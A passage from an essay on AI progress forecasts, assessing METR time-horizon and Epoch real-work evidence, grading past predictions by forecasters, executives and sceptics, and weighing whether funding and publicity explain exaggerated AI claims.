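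The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had few tasks long enough to test the model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If METR overestimated every task's length by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time.

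A more basic worry is that METR's tasks may be toy problems of a new kind. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that, like most AI tests, they are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much of what people do at work is not. METR agrees, and notes that its human testers had no more background than a new employee would and that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. GPT-5's results also varied among tasks of similar length. Of those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

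Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best models succeed about as often on work that takes a week, so the horizon for real research at OpenAI seems to be at least ten times shorter. The gap looks even bigger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. An extrapolation from METR's results gives 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, so that estimate would be about 12 minutes.

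Some of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. METR chooses tasks it knows have a solution, while employees sometimes ask for things that are unclear or can't be done. If more than a fifth of the requests were impossible, no system or person could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. Naam discusses this objection and several others.

The importance of the gap depends on whether it is growing. If the horizon on real work were always ten times shorter than on METR's tasks, and both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be only about a year behind. With a factor of 133, it would be about two years behind. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, success on METR's tasks will predict performance on real work less and less well, as Dreyfus would have expected. Four months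 of data from one company isn't enough to establish whether the gap is growing.

### Epoch's test of its own work

The best evidence that some of the old caution is still justified comes from Epoch AI, which usually reports on how fast AI is improving. Epoch gave AI models tasks its employees regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to staff. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the two best models averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the tasks, because a person who submitted any of this work would have had to revise or redo it.

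The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. None met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of test results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That last weakness may be the most serious, because a system that can't tell good work from bad will have trouble improving its own.

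The result counts less against the models than it seems to, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the models will fail every task that is left, however many others they can do. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the general point long ago when he said that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet". Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

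METR has found a similar weakness in judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

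OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes much the same division of labour. It announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results were worth following up. An AI system that needs someone else to choose its problems and recognise good answers doesn't yet meet the definition of AGI, however well it does the work in between.

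### What larger models may still lack

Critics often point out that neural networks need far more examples than people do. A ten-year-old has heard about 100 million words. Chinchilla was trained on about ten thousand times as many, and newer models on more still. This may matter less than it seems, because a model needs that training only once, and its success in a new job depends on how fast it learns there. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of the levels.

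That is strong evidence against the claim that these systems can't learn anything new from a few examples. But Epoch found that models were relatively bad at picking up patterns from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many graphics in Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one. A game's hidden rules are definite, and the player soon finds out whether a guess was right, but nobody could state the rules of a good chart so precisely. So the objection still holds mainly for lessons that depend on judgement.

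Physical work still gives sceptics some reason for caution. Dreyfus stressed the role of the body, and Rodney Brooks's doubts about robots' sense of touch are a modern version of his point. Driverless taxis now work in several cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen, and with people on call to help. A sceptic can fairly say that the machine Herbert Simon predicted, which could do "any work that a man can do", is still some way off. This is not a strong objection to AGI, though, because AGI as usually defined only has to do intellectual tasks.

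Many experts doubt that larger models will be enough even for intellectual tasks. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of the researchers who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The scaling laws give some support to this view, since each further cut in error takes far more computing power than the one before. Under Hoffmann's formula, larger models also need more training text, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032.

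These experts may well be right, but that would not mean AGI is far off. Developers stopped relying on size alone some time ago. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, as reinforcement learning became more important, and the biggest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The survey was about "current approaches", and some approaches now in use were only just appearing when people answered it. AI may also help find the missing methods. Williams cites a METR assessment that Anthropic's models have been improving on tests at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, with most of the speedup probably due to AI.

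Anyone who expects AGI by 2028 also has to account for these facts. If larger models alone won't get there, the forecast depends on new methods continuing to arrive on time and working on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. New methods have a good recent record of arriving on time, but there is much less evidence that they work on such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to stay hard to establish.

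### When a sceptic should have changed their mind

Sceptics held several different beliefs, and the evidence against each arrived at a different time. The ImageNet result of 2012 should have ended the belief that neural networks were a dead end, but it only tested picture recognition. Someone who still doubted in 2012 that neural networks would ever reason or hold a conversation was not ignoring any evidence.

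By the end of 2020 it was no longer reasonable to think that every ability needed its own program. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples, though it had been trained only to predict text. Together with Kaplan's results, this was a good reason to expect larger models to do better. But sceptics in 2020 could correctly say that it was poor evidence for AGI by any particular date, because nobody knew which abilities a lower prediction error would bring.

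Most of the public noticed the results of scaling in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For people who had read the research, it was smaller news than GPT-3. But ChatGPT made it hard to argue that a computer couldn't discuss everyday matters sensibly, which had been the core of the complaint that AI lacked common sense. It still often made things up and failed at logic, so many careful people doubted that it could reason.

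That doubt became much harder to defend between 2024 and 2026, as models took on longer tasks and then solved problems that had defeated mathematicians, including the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who still maintains in December 2026 that these systems only repeat what they have read has to explain that proof. How recent models have performed against forecasters' expectations is a separate question, but sceptics of the technical case already need different arguments from Lighthill's.

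Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their remaining arguments are about speed and scale, and that even the strongest don't dispute the direction in which AI is heading. His view fits the evidence from Epoch and OpenAI, which gives good grounds to doubt a date such as 2028 for AGI but almost none to doubt that AGI is possible. If models begin to meet Epoch's standard in open-ended research, on tasks Epoch chose before seeing the models' results, the most important remaining objection will also be gone.

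## How recent forecasts of AI progress have fared

If the remaining dispute is mostly about speed, then the accuracy of recent forecasts of that speed matters. People have argued about what Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky meant by their predictions, and neither man gave probabilities. Many recent forecasters have answered precise questions with deadlines, often giving probabilities. Enough of those deadlines have passed to check whether people who follow AI still expect too much too soon.

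### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 people took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. Some were "superforecasters", who had a record of unusually accurate predictions. Others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the organisers scored in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These are the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

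| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of a mistake. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the combined result was much less surprising than that. Both groups still clearly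 underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

This counts against the argument from past overpromising. A reader in 2022 who knew that history might have halved the experts' probabilities to allow for their enthusiasm. The resulting average of 12.3% would have been close to the superforecasters' figure and further from what happened than the experts' own average.

Discounting the experts' optimism would have improved their forecasts of climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Technologists do overpromise, but in this tournament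 they did so about factories and equipment.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. It would have failed badly on the AI questions, so the habit of expecting little change, which helps forecasters on most subjects, may have misled them about AI.

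The organisers also hoped to learn whose estimates of extinction risk to trust, but people who expected catastrophe were about as accurate on questions about the next three years as people who didn't.

### A survey of people who expected AGI soon

The 2022 tournament included many doubters, but a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025 drew mostly people who were enthusiastic or worried about AI. Most of its 421 respondents found it through posts on X or the site's newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter standard than AGI. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If belief in imminent AGI makes people exaggerate, these respondents should have overestimated AI progress.

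Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
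| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents' forecasts were close on three of the five tests, clearly too low on Cybench and somewhat too low on OSWorld. They overestimated only SWE-bench Verified. Their biggest mistake about AI itself was to predict about half the revenue that the companies achieved. Part of the error came from the starting value, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents who explained their reasoning had expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

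The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting more than three times as many Americans to be worried about technology as actually were. People who think about AI all day may overestimate how much others think about it.

Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted near-term progress about as accurately as those who expected them later. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. The survey therefore shows that forecasters with short timelines didn't wildly exaggerate near-term progress, but it can't show that they are right about AGI.

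### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He expected the real world "to diverge quickly" from his story. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them. The yearly counts add up to 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. These numbers are rough, because the grading took about an hour and relied largely on intuition, but they are still impressive for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT.

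Kokotajlo's forecasts were most accurate about the technology. He foresaw models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then systems of several models that check one another's work. Some of his dates were too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had predicted mid-2024, and that AI did well at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, when he had predicted 2025.

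His worst predictions were about society and industry. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, and AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political camps. When Collier (2026) pressed him on both in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he accepted that he had overestimated the factories and probably the propaganda. He denied overestimating how quickly AI would spread. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

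People examine the 2021 story because its predictions turned out well, and nobody has scored most of the other forecasts posted online that year. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be. It describes AI taking over programming and then reaching superhuman intelligence, all during 2027.

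The AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own AI 2027 forecast in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that AI had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace on things it could measure. It had predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. The project had most overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, partly because its starting estimate was too high. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

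At 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power to slow, which would delay these events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These corrections push back one of the most aggressive published forecasts by one to three years.

### Who writes the code

The most disputed forecast by a company head is about programming. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it "may be" writing essentially all of it. People often leave out the "may be" and his next sentence, where he said that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do.

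He didn't say whose code he meant. Even on the most generous reading, that he meant Anthropic's own, he was too early. In October 2025 he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held "on many teams" and not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) put the average nearer 50%, counting only code that staff had merged into the company's shared software. That estimate relied partly on private conversations with employees.

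In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's own figure for May was lower. Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged that month, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Amodei was therefore wrong about the date, but the missed deadline didn't prove his claim empty, since most of what he predicted happened within fourteen months.

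Outside the AI companies it is taking longer, and the answer depends heavily on how people count:

- Developers at more than 400 companies estimated that AI wrote 51.9% of their code in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% in the first, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026).
- In 5,682 repositories behind widely used open-source software, programmers declared AI involvement in 5.32% of changes in July 2026, as *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found. This is a minimum, because many people who use AI don't say so.
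- A study from Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* estimated that AI had already helped with about a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024.

None of these figures measures how much more programmers get done. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. DX found that the median change developers submitted grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year, and longer code is often worse. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

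### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was partly right about narrow tasks. In 2020 a Google system beat all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. But radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for the result, and hospitals kept hiring them. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His advice about training was bad because following it would have made a shortage of radiologists worse.

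Elon Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars have missed more often and by wider margins. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. In October 2025 he said that Tesla's new robotaxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. Brooks reports that by November the target was to double a fleet of about 30. Musk also wanted the service in six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, and it reached none of them in the form he had announced.

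Other senior executives made predictions like Musk's. Brooks keeps a list of twenty about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen should have come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none has. He applies a strict standard, under which Waymo's taxis don't count as driverless because people in a control centre sometimes tell them what to do. The taxis do carry passengers with no driver on board, but the executives had promised cars that could manage without remote help.

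### How the sceptics did

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year. He says they have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. Enthusiasts called him a pessimist for predicting that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, but their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. His latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), marks several more predictions as correct ahead of time. One is that no robot would be able to help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He says nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of these tasks.

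Brooks's format makes his record look better, though. Most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if it happens sooner. Somebody who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every technology would have an almost perfect record so far. Brooks's dates are much bolder than that, and they were useful because the executives were promising the same things sooner. But it is easier to tell from this kind of record that other people were too optimistic than whether Brooks was too pessimistic.

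Brooks's grading of his own predictions is harder to accept where the technology moved fast. He predicted that no big American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any destination before 2032. Waymo had something very like it in San Francisco by the end of 2024. Brooks puts this prediction in a special category, "hemming and hawing", because of Waymo's remote staff. He also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. Language models are a form of deep learning, so the prediction looks half right at best.

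He was about right in expecting conversational systems that could keep track of a long context and avoid obvious repetition to reach the public in 2025. Cautious forecasters can evidently be accurate about AI, at least when they give a date.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of neural networks, is harder to score. His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), argued that making networks bigger would not make them reliable and that they needed to be combined with the rules and symbols of older AI. He gave no deadline, so no single result can refute him. The title was badly wrong about the next four years, but the essay itself was more accurate. Language models still make confident mistakes, and some of their greatest successes in mathematics have come from pairing them with the exact symbolic rules of Lean. But Marcus's readers in 2022 would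 have been no better prepared for those successes than the superforecasters were.

### Scores from 2026

In January 2026, the author of the blog Planned Obsolescence named an easier and a harder milestone in each of five areas, giving the easier ones about an 80% chance of happening during the year and the harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked them in mid-August:

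| Area | Easier milestone | Harder milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem: done | Write a publishable paper from scratch: arguably done |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player of Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel: probably done | Make a ten-hour game of high quality: not done |
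| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film fit for a festival: not done, but possible by the end of the year |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding: clearly not done |

The author thought that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than the January forecasts implied. In January, some people had told the author that the forecasts probably predicted too much progress. Progress was greatest in mathematics and least clear in party planning, which depends on parents replying to emails.

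A longer record comes from the annual State of AI Report (2026), which makes about ten one-year predictions in each edition and grades them the following year. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It attributes the misses mostly to timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. One of its worst misses was a sceptical forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. The report doesn't give probabilities for its predictions, so a 48% success rate could reflect overconfidence or just a preference for predicting unlikely events.

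### Which claims come too early

The errors depend a good deal on what people were predicting.

| Kind of claim | Usual error | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Too late among general forecasters; about right among people who follow AI closely | The 2022 tournament; the AI Digest survey |
| Revenue | Mostly too low | The AI Digest survey; *AI 2027* |
| Use of chatbots | Too low | Kokotajlo's 2021 story |
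| Usefulness at work | Too early | Amodei on code; Hinton on radiologists; *AI 2027* on research |
| Machines in the physical world | Much too early | Musk and other executives on driverless cars |
| Dates for AGI | Too early where the date has passed; most are still open | Kokotajlo on his colleagues' expectations |

At least one revenue forecast may have been too high. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, also predicted that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The best figure *How did Leo do?* found was $60 billion, about three months before that deadline. Another review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rated three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided.

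Revenue could run ahead of forecasts while usefulness at work lagged because a company will pay for a tool that saves each programmer an hour a day, even if the tool is nowhere near replacing any of them. Forecasters who predict that AI will replace workers have to be right about every part of a job, including the parts no test covers. Driverless cars also need permits, factories and a very low accident rate, so executives who judged them by a good demonstration were bound to predict their arrival too early.

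Forecasts of AGI are more like forecasts of usefulness at work than forecasts of test scores, because AGI must also handle the parts of intellectual work that tests don't cover. Kokotajlo says that Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei still expected AI at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. At the same event, Demis Hassabis gave human-level AI a 50% chance by the end of the decade. In 2022, the superforecasters had given only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts had given 9%.

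Recent scores can be used to estimate roughly how much to discount present forecasts. Amodei's later deadline, for Nobel-level AI, was about two years away when he repeated it. If AI moves at 65% of the expected pace, as it did for *AI 2027* in 2025, those two years become three, which moves the date to about the end of 2028. His forecast about code was further off. He seemed to expect 90% after four or five months, and Anthropic was reporting a little over 80% after fourteen, at least three times as long. The same error would move the Nobel-level date to late 2031 or later. Two forecasts are limited evidence for a correction, and errors may be larger when the goal is harder to define than a share of code, but nothing in the recent scores supports extending the two years to fifty.

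## Money and publicity as an explanation of exaggerated claims

Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, whose forecasts about code and driverless cars were too early, both run companies that depend on investors. Many critics think this explains most of the hype about AI, past and present. People exaggerate when they need funding or attention, and AI researchers have always needed both. If the critics are right, Herbert Simon's failed predictions are relevant to present forecasts even though the technology has changed completely, because researchers still have the same reasons to exaggerate.

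Competition for funding can produce exaggerated claims even when nobody lies. Suppose ten laboratories honestly estimate how long it will take to build some machine. The right answer is 20 years, and their estimates are spread evenly from 11 to 29. A funder who wants quick results gives the grant to the laboratory that said 11. The average estimate was correct, but the public will hear mostly from the laboratory with the money. Once the others see how the funder chooses, some of them will probably start giving shorter estimates than they believe.

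### Military grants and the 1960s forecasts

The US military paid for much of the early American AI research. In 1963 its research agency ARPA (later DARPA) gave MIT about $2 million, with few conditions, for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. That changed after 1969, when Congress used the Mansfield Amendment to require the agency to favour research with a definite military purpose over basic research.

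Hans Moravec later told the historian Daniel Crevier that researchers had got into trouble with DARPA because their first promises were much too optimistic and they delivered far less. They felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, had said much the same in the 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes. When money for AI was hard to get, Winston said, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." He feared that the new fad would end in disappointment, "as happened before."

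Winston blamed a shortage of money, but that doesn't fit the dates of the famous forecasts. Simon made his first in 1957, before ARPA existed, and Minsky published his in 1967, when ARPA was still funding the field generously. Money became scarce in the 1970s, when such forecasts had become rare. Winston and Moravec may have had grant proposals in mind, which the public rarely saw. The need for money probably explains many broken promises to funders, but it is a weaker explanation of the predictions people quote today.

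Simple error explains those claims at least as well as money or publicity does. At a conference in 2006, with no grant at stake, John McCarthy said the main reason the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him was that "AI is harder than we thought." The computer scientists who answered the 1972 survey also had little to gain from their answers, and most of their predictions were too early as well. But the two best-known cautious researchers of the early 1960s, Claude Shannon and John Pierce, had both made their careers at Bell Labs, where telephone customers paid for the research. Their caution fits the funding explanation, though they are only two people.

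### Expert systems and the race with Japan

In the 1980s AI researchers had products to sell. Edward Feigenbaum helped found Teknowledge, which built expert systems, and Frederick Hayes-Roth worked there when he predicted that AI would replace lawyers and doctors.

Japan's Fifth Generation project let researchers in other countries ask for money by arguing that Japan's methods might work soon, without having to show that their own would. The US government spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, and in Britain the Alvey report restored the funding that James Lighthill's report had ended. When Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about Japan in 1983, they were exaggerating a rival's prospects, which can bring in as much funding as exaggerating one's own.

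Several people who stood to gain from the AI boom spoke against it, including Winston, Minsky, Roger Schank and Drew McDermott. They were probably thinking of their longer-term interests. A laboratory that exaggerates keeps the grant for itself, but the whole field suffers when funders lose patience, so no single laboratory can prevent an AI winter just by being honest. This may be why McDermott asked his colleagues to discipline themselves together.

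### The part played by the press

Journalists need readers much as researchers need grants. In the 1970 *Life* article with the disputed Minsky quotation, Brad Darrach also wrote that other AI researchers found the timetable a little wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. He added that many computer scientists dismissed talk of machine autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". Darrach's reporting was too unreliable for any of this to be good evidence of what researchers thought. But even his article included these doubts, though people remember it for the prediction of three to eight years.

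Reporters and editors made some of the exaggerated claims that people now count as AI's overpromising, so a scientist can get a reputation for hype without having exaggerated anything.

### What investors pay for now

By 2018 venture capitalists were putting $40 billion a year into AI, twice as much as the year before, according to a figure in Scientific American. In November 2026 Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about eighty times the whole budget of the Strategic Computing Initiative, before adjusting for inflation.

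*Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its debut. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so investors were paying about 22 times its annual sales at that rate. A price like that depends mostly on what people think AI will be able to do years from now. Shareholders, including many of the people whose forecasts the public hears, get richer if the public comes to expect more of AI.

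### Warnings as advertising

Many critics now say that warnings of danger serve the same purpose, and they call this "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype."

Vinsel mainly criticized academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts and then worry about the consequences. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies this criticism to software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Critics who warn that such software will manipulate whole populations imply that it works. A better complaint is that it doesn't work and wrongly rejects job applicants.

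Later writers turned the word "criti-hype" against the companies. In September 2026 a researcher called Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and Evan Hubinger then estimated the risk at more than 10%. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the campaign group Pull the Plug, describes criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". When a new catastrophe is announced, Jones can't tell whether it is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner". He is just as angry with journalists, who he thinks repeat round numbers and seldom ask for evidence. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) adds the political motive that companies can put off awkward questions about copyright and surveillance while regulators worry about extinction.

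In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) argues that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important. He says they warned about jobs until 2023 and switched to extinction when the jobs failed to disappear. His chronology is wrong. The effective altruists whom Dylan Matthews met in 2015 were already talking about the dangers of AI, and Jacobin, which is hostile to the warnings, says that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI that year. At least some of these people therefore feared AI before OpenAI existed. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar point about Musk, who gave $10 million for work on keeping AI beneficial two years before critics first accused him of warning people to win the technical race.

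It isn't clear that the warnings sell shares. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts about this shortly after Coxon resigned. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought they might, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. Naveen Sarma of S&P said the end of civilisation didn't usually come up in his meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky reported a fear that doom talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's holdings. These are opinions, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on share prices.

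Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, because the company wrote it for people deciding whether to buy its shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus says the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length proves little, though, since the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not known for posing such risks, runs to 50,400 words. Companies must disclose important risks, and investors can sue them for leaving one out.

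Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot" to look like a normal company. He takes the danger very seriously himself, so he sets a high standard for such warnings. But if Anthropic believed that talk of extinction sold shares, it is odd that it toned it down for the buyers. A critic could reply that sounding normal also sells shares. That may be true, but if a commercial motive fits whatever the company says, it doesn't explain why the company says one thing rather than another.

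### What a motive does not show

Rejecting a claim because of its source or the speaker's motive is called the genetic fallacy. If a man who sells fire extinguishers says your kitchen is on fire, it is still worth looking. A motive makes a person's word less informative, as when a forecaster would predict "AGI within twenty years" whatever the evidence, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

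Some critics distinguish whether the warnings are profitable from whether they are true. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, says that the risks can be real even if the warnings are good for business, "intentional or not". Jacobin accepts that Coxon and Hubinger probably mean what they say, and argues separately that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. If that argument is right, the warnings are mistaken, but whether it is right doesn't depend on who profits from them.

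A claimant's motive matters least where anyone can check the result. Levent Alpöge released his computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The proof was very good publicity for the company, but it would be just as valid if publicity had been the only reason for releasing it.

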